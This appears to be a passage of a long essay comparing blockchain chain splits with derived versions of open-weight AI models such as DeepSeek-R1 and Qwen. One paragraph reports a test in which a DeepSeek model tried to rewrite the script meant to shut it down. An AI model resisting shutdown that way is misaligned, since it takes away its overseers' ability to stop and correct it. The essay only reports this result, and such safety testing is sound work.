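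As after any split, people who held bitcoins also held the new coin. On 3 August, a unit of Bitcoin Cash was worth about $425 and a bitcoin about $2,760 (Nusca, 2017, *The Bitcoin Cash vs Bitcoin Battle Is Heating Up*). Bitcoin's price was higher than a week earlier. Bitcoin Cash traded at this price even though Coinbase had rejected it, which shows that a minority chain can have a market price without the largest exchange.

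Lee, Moroz and Parkes (2020), in *The Political Economy of Blockchain Governance*, suggest that some earlier attempts to enlarge Bitcoin's blocks failed because they were too moderate. In their model, users' ideal policies are spread along a line, and users also value a large network. A small change may not compensate anyone for joining a smaller network, whereas a larger change attracts the people who care most. By their account, proposals for 2, 4 and even 7 MB blocks failed, but 8 MB succeeded. Similarly, in the table above, a chain needs 40% of users at a preference of 2 but only 5% at a preference of 9.

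But one of the failed proposals, Bitcoin XT in 2015, also started at 8 MB. It would have activated only if 75% of recent blocks signalled support, while Bitcoin Cash split on a fixed date without requiring a majority. The different activation rules explain the contrast at least as well as the different sizes.

Bitcoin Cash then faced the difficulty trap that later caught the BIP-110 branch. It inherited Bitcoin's difficulty, and at the prices of 3 August a miner earned only 15% as much for the same work. Its developers had prepared an emergency rule that cut difficulty by 20% whenever six blocks took more than about twelve hours. Nine such cuts reduce difficulty to 13% of its starting level, at which point mining Bitcoin Cash earns slightly more than mining Bitcoin.

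The same rule would have greatly sped up the BIP-110 branch in 2026. Suppose the branch had kept the 0.15% of the hash rate that Dashjr estimated. Its first six blocks would have taken about four weeks, and each later block would have taken 20% less time than the one before. After roughly seven weeks, blocks would have arrived every couple of hours, whereas Bitcoin's normal adjustment would have taken 25 years to arrive. But a node without the update rejects a block with too little work, so an emergency cut in difficulty is a hard fork. Supporters of BIP-110 had promised a soft fork and expected the other miners to join them.

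The emergency rule made mining unstable. Miners arrived when Bitcoin Cash's mining difficulty was low, found blocks much faster than one every ten minutes, and left when the next adjustment raised the difficulty. *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (2019) calls this "fickle mining" and models it as a game between two coins that the same machines can mine. Fickle mining can lead to an equilibrium in which only a committed faction, such as Bitmain, still mines the less valuable coin after the difficulty rises. On 13 November 2017, Bitcoin Cash replaced the rule with one that adjusts difficulty after every block. According to the paper, that change brought the two coins close to stable coexistence.

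If miners go where they earn most, two such coins should split the hash rate in proportion to their prices. With Bitcoin Cash at $425 and Bitcoin at $2,760, Bitcoin Cash would get about 13% of the total. A minority chain with a suitable difficulty rule can therefore keep running on whatever hash rate its price attracts, though the lower that hash rate, the easier its payments are to attack.

### SegWit2x and its futures

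The other plan for larger blocks, SegWit2x, had much more formal support. In the New York Agreement of May 2017, developers and miners agreed that Bitcoin would adopt SegWit and then, in November, double its block cap to 2 MB through a hard fork. Miners with more than 80% of the hash rate signalled for the plan. Its organisers wanted to move all of Bitcoin to the new rules, so they would have considered a minority chain a failure.

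Before the date, the exchange Bitfinex let customers turn a bitcoin into two tokens, one for each possible chain. After a split, each token would become a coin on its chain. If the split never happened, the SegWit2x token would be worth nothing. Because the two tokens together could always be exchanged for one bitcoin, their relative prices showed how traders divided the value between the chains. The price of the SegWit2x token combined two judgements:

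token price, in bitcoins = probability of a split × share of the value the new chain would get

A price of 0.15 could mean that traders were certain of a split and expected the new chain to take 15% of the value, or that they gave the split an even chance and expected the new chain to take 30%. In either case, they did not expect the new chain to replace Bitcoin. The SegWit2x token traded far below the token for the existing chain, and on 8 November the organisers called off the fork because they had not built enough consensus.

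Miner signalling was misleading here, although nine years later it accurately predicted the failure of BIP-110. Miners risk no money by signalling, so low signalling is better evidence of a lack of support than high signalling is of support. By contrast, people who buy a token lose money if they are wrong.

Biais and colleagues use SegWit2x to illustrate their all-or-none result. Miners should not adopt an upgrade if they expect the other miners not to, however much some of them would gain from it. The SegWit2x agreement could not by itself make miners expect the others to adopt, because it did not bind the many users and businesses who had never signed it.

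### Bitcoin SV and the contest of hash rate

Bitcoin Cash's developers planned regular hard forks so that upgrades would become routine and nobody would be left on an old version. On 15 November 2018 the community split over one of them. One group, Bitcoin ABC, kept the block size cap at 32 MB and added new features, while its rival, Bitcoin SV, raised the cap to 128 MB. The schedule may have made the dispute worse, because everyone had to install new software and keeping the old version was not a safe compromise.

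Supporters of Bitcoin ABC and Bitcoin SV each moved large amounts of hash rate to their own chain in what observers called a "hash war". But hash rate can't decide a split in which each side's nodes reject the other's blocks. To do damage, a miner has to mine on the rival's chain under the rival's rules and build a longer branch that reverses recent payments. Bitcoin SV supporters threatened to do this, and Bitcoin ABC responded with a rule under which its nodes refuse to undo more than ten blocks.

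Bitcoin ABC's chain accumulated more work, but both chains survived. Bitcoin SV had a wealthy backer, the entrepreneur Calvin Ayre. According to Lopp, Ayre controlled several companies and a fair amount of hash rate but could not persuade much of the Bitcoin Cash community to follow. His resources were enough to keep Bitcoin SV's chain alive, which takes far fewer people than winning over most of the community.

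*Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* also analyses the contest and reports that it confirms the model. But the contest is a single episode in which both sides had strong reasons besides mining income to keep going, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary miners would behave.

### The restart of the BIP-110 chain

At the end of August 2026, Luke Dashjr's group restarted the stalled chain with a hard fork. His draft specification replaces SHA256d, the hash function that Bitcoin's miners use, with BLAKE2b, so existing Bitcoin machines cannot mine the new chain. The hard fork also reduced the maximum block size. Dashjr argues that under the old algorithm the chain would have depended on miners who had already left and who could have returned at any time and overwhelmed it. He also cites ASICBoost, the shortcut that had made Bitcoin Cash attractive to Bitmain, as a sign that SHA256d is weakening.

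The change also freed the chain from the difficulty trap. At block 961,640, the first under the new algorithm, the specification makes the puzzle 2²², or about 4.2 million, times easier, which cuts the expected number of guesses per block from about 5.5 × 10²³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁷. Finding a block every ten minutes then takes about 220 trillion BLAKE2b guesses a second. Bitcoin's miners were making roughly 910 quintillion SHA256d guesses a second before the split. The two rates don't compare directly because the algorithms need different hardware, but they give an idea of how small the restarted network was expected to be. The cut applies only once, whereas Bitcoin Cash's emergency rule could lower the difficulty again if miners left again.

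The first new block had to include a *New York Post* headline from 30 August, which proves that nobody had mined it in secret weeks before. But the restart created another coordination problem. Although Dashjr had accused the majority of a "hostile hard fork", his own specification now describes itself as a hard fork that every node must install. BIP-110 nodes that did not update would reject the new blocks and remain stuck where they were.

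Bitcoin Gold had earlier changed its mining algorithm when it split from Bitcoin in October 2017, to exclude specialised mining machines. Its developers said a few manufacturers had too much power over miners. But a small coin with a new algorithm runs on little hash rate, so an attacker needs little to overpower it. In May 2018 attackers gathered more hash rate than Bitcoin Gold's miners had and reversed payments they had made to exchanges. BLAKE2b protects Dashjr's chain from Bitcoin's miners, but not from anyone with enough BLAKE2b hardware.

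The restarted coin had no market at first. On 1 September, 채 (2026) reported in *비트코인 채굴 알고리즘 9월1일 BLAKE2b로 교체…BIP-110 실패 후 두번째 반란* that no exchange or wallet supported it and that Dashjr had left the mining pool Ocean to go ahead with the restart.

About 11.6% of listening nodes were stuck on the BIP-110 branch in August. If the same share of users were on it, the tipping-point model implies that they would stay together only if they valued its rules at least 77% as much as being on the same chain as everyone else. With a 0.15% share, the figure rises to 99.7%. Few people care that much about how a currency limits stored data. But someone can run a node on the small chain out of conviction and still use ordinary bitcoin to pay for things, so the chain can keep some supporters without having an economy.

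### What a small chain needs

The difficulty rule determines whether a small chain can produce blocks at all. If it can, people still need somewhere to trade its coins. Lee and colleagues model this as a minimum share of users below which exchanges do not list a coin. If the new chain falls below that share, the fork fails, and if the old chain does, the new chain takes all the users. Users who expect a coin to go unlisted therefore have a reason to leave before that happens.

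Minority chains also need money for development. Bitcoin Gold's developers created 100,000 coins for themselves before opening the chain to other miners, and they hid a 0.5% fee in the code they offered to mining pools. Miners took some time to remove the fee. Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin SV relied on rich supporters instead. Arruñada and Garicano (2018), in *Blockchain*, consider the usual ways to pay developers, such as creating coins in advance or taxing members, insufficient. They also point out that people may want the option to split despite its drawbacks, because whoever controls the main chain has less power to exploit users who can leave and take the ledger with them.

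A chain also needs to pay the people who produce its blocks. *Tokenomics and blockchain fragmentation*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models validators, who approve blocks on chains that do not use mining. Each validator is unsure whether enough others will do their part, which leads to a single equilibrium where validators support the chain only if the reward reaches a minimum. A small chain is likely to struggle to offer that much because it pays in a coin of low and uncertain value.

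Money cannot sustain a minority chain that people have no reason to use. Bitcoin Cash offered more room for payments and lower fees, and Ethereum Classic offered a ledger that nobody had edited to reverse a theft. BIP-110 mainly offered restrictions, and Lopp points out that it would have removed functions and reduced miners' fees, while the earlier Bitcoin forks all promised something of economic interest. BIP-110's supporters valued a ledger used only for money, but they could get most of that benefit by ignoring the stored data on the main chain, where everyone else already was.

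## Which version of an open-weight model counts as the official one

Consensus rules and exchanges usually settle which chain people call bitcoin, but open-weight models have no equivalent of either. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but no software rejects altered copies of it, and no exchange decides which copy is called R1. People rely instead on the developer's repository, the hash of a weight file, a hosting service's default version, or download counts, each of which can point to a different version of the model.

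### Four candidates for the official version

The developer's repository does not always identify a single official version. A model hub shows which account published each file, but a developer can publish quite different models under one name. R1 is too large for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released small versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's outputs. One of these, which Fortune (2025) ran on a MacBook, answered a request for information about China's president, Xi Jinping, that the online R1 would not answer. Someone who reports how "DeepSeek" answers questions about Xi could mean either model.

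People also get models from places other than the official repository. Meta makes people apply for access to Llama 3, and *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) describes discussions in which users who could not get access pointed each other to copies that others had uploaded. One of the most persistent Hugging Face communities in the study had formed around Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral.

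A hash solves the problem of re-uploaded copies. If a stranger's file has the same hash as Meta's, the files are identical and it doesn't matter who hosts them. For most other purposes a hash is too strict. Rounding the weights to 8 bits or saving the same numbers in another format changes it completely, and comparing hashes can't show whether a change affects the model's answers. A hash also covers only the file, not settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The same weights give different answers at different temperatures, and DeepSeek recommends 1.3 for general conversation.

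Many people use a model through a website or an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to it, and never handle the file. For them the official version is whatever the host runs, and the host may add its own filters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending 646 politically sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's API, which for some topics returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". That message comes from the service, but the weights also produce censored answers. *R1dacted* (2025) documents refusals and stock pro-government answers from copies of R1 running on private machines.

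Filters can change more than political answers. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them. A week later DeepSeek published a policy under which its hosted service and its downloadable weights need separate approvals, so it may offer a model online that nobody can download. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has already done this temporarily, offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API first and promising the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026).

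A host can also change versions without telling each user. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, lists entries such as "Decider Latest" that always redirect to the newest model in a family. A program that uses such an entry switches models even if its owner changes nothing.

Download counts produce clear winners, since less than 1% of the models on Hugging Face get most of the downloads, but they are an imperfect measure of use. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds less to the count than a hobbyist who downloads it ten times. Quantized copies under other accounts are counted separately.

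### Why users do not have to agree

These candidates can point to four different versions without causing much trouble, because people who use different versions of a model seldom need to agree, unlike the two sides of a payment. If one lawyer summarises a contract with R1 and another uses a fine-tune of R1, each can read the other's summary, and no shared ledger requires them to record a single result.

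After a chain split, two coins compete for the same buyers, and selling one lowers its price for everyone who still holds it. But copies of a model's weights are not scarce, and a copy works just as well for its owner if everyone else deletes theirs.

The original developer of an open-weight model also remains identifiable. Nobody owns Bitcoin, so each side could claim in August 2026 that the other had left it. The name DeepSeek-R1, however, refers to a model that one company made. Someone who fine-tunes R1 may argue that the new version is better, but can't sensibly claim that it is the original.

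In the coordination model of the previous section, β is the value of being on the same version as everyone else. If a minority prefers its own version by d, it holds together as long as it makes up at least (1 − d/β)/2 of all users. With d fixed at 1:

| Value of sharing a version (β) | Smallest minority that can hold together |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1.25 | 10% |
| 1 or less | No minimum: one person is enough |

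A currency belongs near the top of this table. For an AI model, β is close to zero, so a mild preference for a version is enough for one person to keep using it. Anyone with enough disk space can also keep several versions and use a different one for each task.

β is not quite zero, because some costs fall when many people use the same version. Tools are one example, since the software that loads and runs a model has to support its structure. But a fine-tune keeps its parent's structure, so software written for the parent will normally run it too. Tools therefore draw people towards a family of models and have little effect on which member they choose.

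Each new version needs its own quantized files, and volunteers are more likely to make them for a popular version. Evaluation results apply only to the exact version tested. A company that has checked one version for its own purposes has to repeat the work if it switches, or trust that nothing important has changed.

Hosting probably has the most influence on which version counts as official, but only for large models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each. Few people own a machine that can run it, so most depend on hosts, and a host has a reason to keep only versions with enough customers to pay for the hardware. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 14 at 4 bits, which fits on a good home computer. Its users can keep an unpopular version running without a host.

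### Communities that move on

If β is small, derived models should multiply without much conflict. Choksi and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They collected records of all 1,122,334 models uploaded to Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024, along with the comments and proposed changes on each model's page. Only 94,997 models (8.5%) had any comments or proposed changes. On average, these models had about two participants, and their activity lasted 43 days.

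Choksi and colleagues took models with at least 100 days of activity and lined up their histories by starting date. Comments peaked soon after release, fell steeply and levelled off at a low rate after about 50 days. Larger communities declined more consistently. On Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise, communities with more than 100 contributors generally scored below −0.3. In open-source software, by contrast, popular projects usually last longer. Choksi and colleagues call the pattern model obsolescence and attribute it to developers' incentives, because a developer with limited computing power would rather train a better model than keep improving an old one.

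People kept using the site. Comments in the last three months of the data were 769% higher than in the first three, and new models were up 1,410%. Many users moved as a group from one release to the next, which the researchers call nomadic activity. Their main example is models tagged MLX, Apple's framework for running machine learning on its own chips. Each new release drew a burst of comments, often from people having trouble running the model, and then most models had no activity at all. These users stayed with a tool rather than a model, as one would expect if tools provide most of the remaining pull.

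A few models had a persistent community. The ranking that identified them gives more weight to ten people who come back every week than to fifty who comment once. Geneformer, a model of gene activity, was unusual because outsiders contributed substantial technical changes. Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech recognition model, was more typical. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of its comments, mostly answers to support questions.

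Choksi and colleagues say the closest equivalent in software would be "a hostile fork occurring every 50 days". The rate is informative, but "hostile" is misleading. The developers who left OpenOffice, a free office suite, to build LibreOffice were in dispute with the project's owner. People who stop discussing one model because a better one has come out usually have no such dispute. The paper's more useful conclusion is that the threat of a fork gives dissenters less influence over a model than over a software project, because the community has usually moved to a newer base before anyone can organise a fork.

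This evidence measures discussion rather than use. Someone whose model works has little reason to comment, and a model whose page has no comments may still run inside many products. The researchers also note that much of the conversation takes place on Discord and Reddit. New releases have continued since their data ended. By late November 2026, Willison had compared drawings from four generations of one Chinese model family, GLM 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4, and found a sharp change of style between 5.2 and 5.3.

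### R1 1776

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity published a retrained DeepSeek-R1 and named it R1 1776, after the year of the US Declaration of Independence. It is the closest thing so far to a contentious fork of a model. R1 refused to answer questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, or repeated the Chinese government's position, and Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning without first removing this political censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the commercial example that R1 was less useful to someone who wanted to know how Nvidia's shares would react if China invaded Taiwan.

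The censorship was in R1's weights, so Perplexity had to change them. It had experts list about 300 topics censored in China, then built a classifier to recognise questions on those topics in several languages. The classifier picked out 40,000 prompts that users had allowed the company to use for training. Perplexity paired the prompts with factual answers and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company did not disclose where the answers came from. Within days of the release, a user on the model's Hugging Face page asked for the training data (Jefeng, in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*).

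Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Its model card describes it as fully uncensored and on a par with R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

Outside tests were less favourable. In March 2025 a pseudonymous developer, xlr8harder, gave several models 50 politically sensitive requests in different languages. Business Ghana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 refused many of the requests in Chinese. The developer suspected that the retraining had not fully carried over between languages.

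A smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters and descended from Meta's Llama, failed in a more surprising way. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared its 16-bit version with a copy quantized to 8 bits. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the 16-bit version refused. Perhaps the retraining had changed many weights so little that rounding undid part of the change. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but served the quantized one to its paying customers, a mismatch it had fixed by 8 April 2025. If xlr8harder tested the model through Perplexity's service, quantization might also explain some of the refusals in Chinese.

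So for several weeks R1 1776 had two official versions, both from the same company and under the same name, and one of them still had the censorship the model was made to remove. The repository pointed to one version and the host's default to the other. A hash would have shown that the files differed, but not that one of them still censored.

R1 1776 did not displace R1. It drew 202 discussion threads and about 1,500 likes within days. Its model card later showed 57,030 downloads in a month, eleven fine-tunes and twelve quantized copies, and Hugging Face counted it as one of 285 fine-tunes of R1. Hosts then lost interest. On its *R1 1776* page, the reseller BazaarLink says it retired the model on 1 May 2026. OpenRouter's *R1 1776* page still describes the model but shows no price, whereas Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, "powered by DeepSeek R1", is still on sale. That product's name does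 not show which descendant of R1 its customers are using.

Meanwhile DeepSeek kept releasing models without reference to the fork. In May 2025 it released R1-0528, a revised R1. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) drew on 50 questions that the testing project SpeechMap had asked in English, Chinese and Finnish, and found that R1-0528's answers on China differed from those of DeepSeek's earlier models. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, and anyone who moved to it stopped using both R1 and R1 1776. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) calls V4 the company's most significant update since the model that rattled markets in early 2025.

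One reason the original didn't suffer is that most of its users weren't asking about Tiananmen. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that censorship has not stopped Chinese models from competing on the world market. In the coordination model, a few users strongly preferred the fork, most had almost no preference for it, and β was too small to make either group follow the other.

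### Derived versions of Qwen in 2026

In late 2026 three companies published altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. On 21 October the security company Hirundo released a version of Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software. On 31 October Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B without its political censorship. Six days later Nous Research released Arete-27B, which it had trained from the same Qwen3.8-27B model "to reinforce Western values" (*Introducing Arete-27B*, 2026). Nous Research argued that the leading laboratories share a very similar worldview and that open models let people build alternatives. Unlike Perplexity, it released its training data and its 803-prompt test along with the weights.

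Interpretic tested its altered model and the original on 145 political questions in Chinese, taken from an academic study. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that the original censored 98 of the 113 politically sensitive questions and the altered version censored 4. Another language model, which Interpretic did not name, made these judgements. Hirundo reports a similar improvement on its own 500-question test, where the share of answers that were censored, biased or propagandistic fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Both companies were measuring their own products, and R1 1776 is a good reason to wait for outside tests before relying on such figures.

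These companies did not contest Alibaba's claim to the name Qwen. Nous Research gave its model a Greek name, and Interpretic and Hirundo presented theirs as modified versions. Alibaba did not have to defend the original either. The English edition of *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports finding no response from the Qwen team by 1 November. A user can run Arete, Interpretic's version and the original on one computer and compare their answers.

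Some differences between versions arise without any dispute. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model that researchers distilled from a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's output said there was no evidence of camps for Uyghurs in China, while the distilled model's output said evidence shows China held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Distillation can therefore remove a political position from a model, much as quantization restored one to R1 1776.

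### Which lessons carry over

Forking gives users less power over the developer of a model than over the developers of a blockchain. Arruñada and Garicano value the option to split a chain because users who leave take part of the currency's value with them. Alibaba loses nothing directly when someone alters Qwen. It might lose some hosting customers, but they are more likely to leave for a rival's newer base model. Dissatisfied users of a model can influence its developer mainly by switching to a competitor, as customers of most other products do.

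A successful fork is also unlikely to take over the original model's name the way EGCS took over GCC's when the GCC maintainers adopted its code. *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs* suggests treating fine-tunes as forks and adapters as lists of changes that people could merge, but leaves open how to resolve conflicts when two forks change the same weights. A technical solution would not be enough to settle a dispute like the one over R1. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid generative AI services from producing content that incites the subversion of state power. DeepSeek serves the public in China, so it could hardly adopt Perplexity's changes even if it wanted to.

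Likes, downloads and comments take about as little effort as setting up a node in a cryptocurrency fork, so they are similarly weak evidence of support. They show that people noticed a version, not that they depend on it. Better evidence would be a host that keeps a version running on expensive hardware or a company that has built a product on it, since both lose money if they choose badly.

Hosts also resemble exchanges because a business's default determines what most of its customers mean by a name. A host has less influence than an exchange over people who use other services, since its choice doesn't change the value of their copies. But its own customers are less likely to notice a switch. When an exchange gives a ticker to another chain, customers can tell from the price and the list of past payments. Perplexity's customers could judge only by the model's answers, and the quantized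 R1 1776 would have seemed normal to anyone who never asked about China.

A single official version still matters when someone has to rely on another person's result, as in a safety test, a scientific comparison or a contract. Bitcoin users can let their software define a valid block, but people who use models have to write down which version they mean. For a model running on a private machine, that means recording the settings and the hash of the weight file, which also fixes the numerical precision. For a hosted model, the host has to state these and any filters it adds. Rager and colleagues recommend testing the model that customers actually receive, which would have exposed the problem with R1 1776 before the first sale.

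## When the repair itself splits the network

BIP-110 would have limited new transactions but exempted existing coins. A fork meant to undo or prevent a theft can go further and change what people already own. Ethereum forked this way in July 2016 to take money back from a thief, and the people who refused the fork kept a separate chain. In December 2026 Bitcoin's community was arguing over a related step, because advances in code-breaking may let thieves take old coins whose owners never move them.

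### The theft from the DAO

The DAO was a contract, or program, on Ethereum. It collected ether, Ethereum's currency, and its investors voted on how to spend it. An investor who wanted to leave could call the contract's "split" function, which moved their share into a new fund called a child DAO.

On 17 June 2016 Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) warned in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that an attacker was draining the fund through this function. The attacker's program called the function, then called it again before the first call had finished. The DAO paid out each time before recording that the share was gone, so one transaction collected the same share many times. The flaw was only in the DAO's contract, which Ethereum had run as written, and Buterin told exchanges that they could safely resume trading ether.

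The stolen ether had gone into a child DAO, and The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing it for about 27 days, which left time to act. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund, originally worth around $100 million, to another child DAO before anyone else could steal it. Fortune (2016) calls their effort partially successful, since they could not recover the ether the attacker already had.

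### A freeze that opened the network to attack

Buterin first proposed a soft fork that would freeze the ether without giving it to anyone. From a certain block on, miners would reject every transaction that reduced the balance of the DAO or a child DAO. This would stop the attacker from withdrawing the ether when the 27 days ended and give people time to discuss how to return it.

*DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained on 24 June how miners would decide whether to adopt the freeze. Ethereum measures computation in gas, and miners can slightly raise or lower each block's gas limit, which was then about 4.7 million. Miners who wanted the freeze could run version 1.4.8 of Geth, the Ethereum Foundation's node software, with an option that lowered the limit. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, about six days later, every miner who had updated would enforce the freeze, including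 those who had voted against it.

Miners who started Geth without the option voted against the freeze. ForkLog reported that Parity, a rival program, supported it by default. Miners with no opinion therefore voted yes or no depending on which program they ran.

On 28 June Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer, of Cornell University, described a flaw in the planned freeze on the research blog Hacking Distributed (2016). Normally the sender of a transaction pays for the computation it uses, even if it fails. The freeze would have made any transaction that touched the DAO's money invalid, so a miner could not include it in a block or collect a fee for it. But the miner would have had to run the transaction to discover that it was invalid. An attacker could send transactions that used as much computation as a block allowed and touched the DAO's money only at the end. Miners would run them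 without earning a fee while ordinary payments waited. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the flaw on the Foundation's blog the same day and rated its severity high.

Miners quickly pushed the gas limit back above 4 million. According to the DAO Wiki, 30 June passed without a freeze. A follow-up post, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016), argued that even a better-written freeze would have had the same problem, which affects any attempt by most miners to exclude transactions based on what they do when they run. IBTimes UK's *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship* reported that Buterin saw a benefit in this, since a small group of large miners could not change Ethereum on its own. But without the freeze, the community had about three weeks to agree on a hard fork or let the attacker keep the money.

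### The vote and the hard fork

*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), published on 15 July, described the plan. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in a list of accounts to a recovery contract, without a signature from whoever controlled those accounts. The DAO's investors could then withdraw 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens they held.

Geth would let users choose either chain, and an informal coin vote would decide the default. The polling tool, Carbonvote, counted one vote per ether. Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. Even so, Geth's developers chose the polling tool, the block at which voting closed and what the result would decide.

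The vote was 87% in favour, measured by the ether used to vote, and turnout was low. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* wrongly presented this as the share of all ether holders. Bitcoin Magazine pointed out that voting closed in less than 24 hours and that people could learn of it only through a blog post, Twitter and Reddit. Former Ethereum developers had also founded the DAO, and several people at the Foundation owned DAO tokens, so they would get money back if the fork went ahead.

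The hard fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether, that roughly 85% of miners were on the new chain, and that investors had already received about 4.5 million ether. Fortune described the 12 million as coming from the hackers' accounts, but that total included the ether that friendly hackers had rescued. Judging by the dollar values, the attacker had taken about a third of the total.

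Geth's default changed between the soft fork and the hard fork, while Parity's stayed the same:

| Proposal | Geth's default | Parity's default | Result of not updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fork, June 2016 | Against | For | Miners counted as voting against |
| Hard fork, July 2016 | For | For | Nodes stayed on the unaltered chain |

Anyone who wanted to stay on the unaltered chain with up-to-date software had to start Geth with the "oppose-dao-fork" option. On 26 July, Buterin (2016) said in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would put its resources into the forked chain, citing the coin vote and the chain's adoption by applications and other services. Adoption was better evidence than a poll that was free to answer, but the Foundation had influenced it, since its own software had sent most users to that chain.

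The remaining miners and users continued the unaltered chain as Ethereum Classic. Ethereum adjusted its mining difficulty with every block, so the smaller chain did not stall the way the BIP-110 branch did.

### The ledger as a record and the ledger as the rule

Supporters of the hard fork saw the ledger as a record of ownership that people may correct when an entry is plainly wrong. Nobody doubted that the money had come from the DAO's investors. The attacker had not yet been able to spend it, so taking it back harmed no honest recipient, and the fixed rate of 1 ether per 100 tokens made repayment simple. Most miners supported the fork, as did voters holding most of the ether counted in the vote. People who disagreed could keep the old chain, with all their coins on it, so nobody forced them to accept the result.

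Opponents of the repair believed that the ledger determines ownership. In their Declaration of Independence, supporters of Ethereum Classic wrote that "the blockchain represents absolute truth". On this view, a balance is safe because nobody can move it without the right key. Once a majority has moved one balance for a good reason, every other balance depends on what the majority will accept as a good reason, and a government or a wealthy investor can ask it to move another.

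They also objected that the hard fork's supporters were asking everyone else on the platform to rescue investors who had trusted a faulty program. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, stressed that the DAO was only a program running on Ethereum and that nobody had attacked Ethereum itself. He also complained of pressure from Ethereum's developers, including Buterin, and of what looked like veiled threats against opponents. Krawisz, in *Who Controls Ethereum?*, rejected the idea that a governing body could alter a ledger retroactively, and argued that investors would decide which chain survived.

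The theft is still recorded in its original blocks on both chains. The hard fork added a transfer in a later block and changed no other payment. Krawisz was therefore wrong to write that the fork rewrote history so that the theft never happened, and Fortune was wrong to call it a full rollback. Critics could still object that software moved money without the consent of whoever held the key.

Ethereum Classic's survival is good evidence that dissenters could leave, though they lost the Foundation's support, the default settings and most of the applications. Krawisz thought Ethereum Classic might soon take all of Ethereum's value, but Ethereum remained much larger. Investors may have approved of returning the money or simply wanted to be where everyone else was, and either motive would have produced the same outcome.

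The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a valid transaction can be wrongful. If it can't, the DAO's attacker stole nothing. Otherwise, someone has to decide which valid transactions to undo, and in 2016 the best available procedure was a one-day poll that few people answered.

### Replacing Bitcoin's signatures

Bitcoin wallets sign payments with a secret number, the private key, and compute a public key from it using an elliptic curve called secp256k1. That calculation is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to reverse it. Anyone able to reverse it could work out an owner's private key and sign payments as the owner. A large enough quantum computer could do this, and a new mathematical method might let ordinary computers do it too.

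Every chain that split from Bitcoin inherited this scheme. Bitcoin Cash, Bitcoin SV, Bitcoin Gold and the chain that Dashjr restarted each have to change their own rules and persuade their own users to move coins. Moving coins on one chain can also expose coins on another. Most addresses contain only a hash of the public key, and spending reveals the key itself. Someone who held bitcoin before August 2017 has the same keys on Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, so moving their bitcoin to a safer kind of address reveals the public key that still protects their Bitcoin Cash.

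On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day nine contributors to Bitcoin's software made post-quantum signatures their top priority in *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026). They promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for a signature scheme, its use in Bitcoin's scripts and at least one new type of output to hold coins. They knew of no concrete attack and had no private information.

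The nine signers included Pieter Wuille, who posted the statement, and Mark Erhardt, one of the editors who had dealt with BIP-110. All nine signed as individuals and wrote that adoption would depend on Bitcoin's users, as with any other proposal. Roberts (2026), in *Bitcoin faces its biggest crisis yet*, instead attributed the announcement to a group "known as Bitcoin Core".

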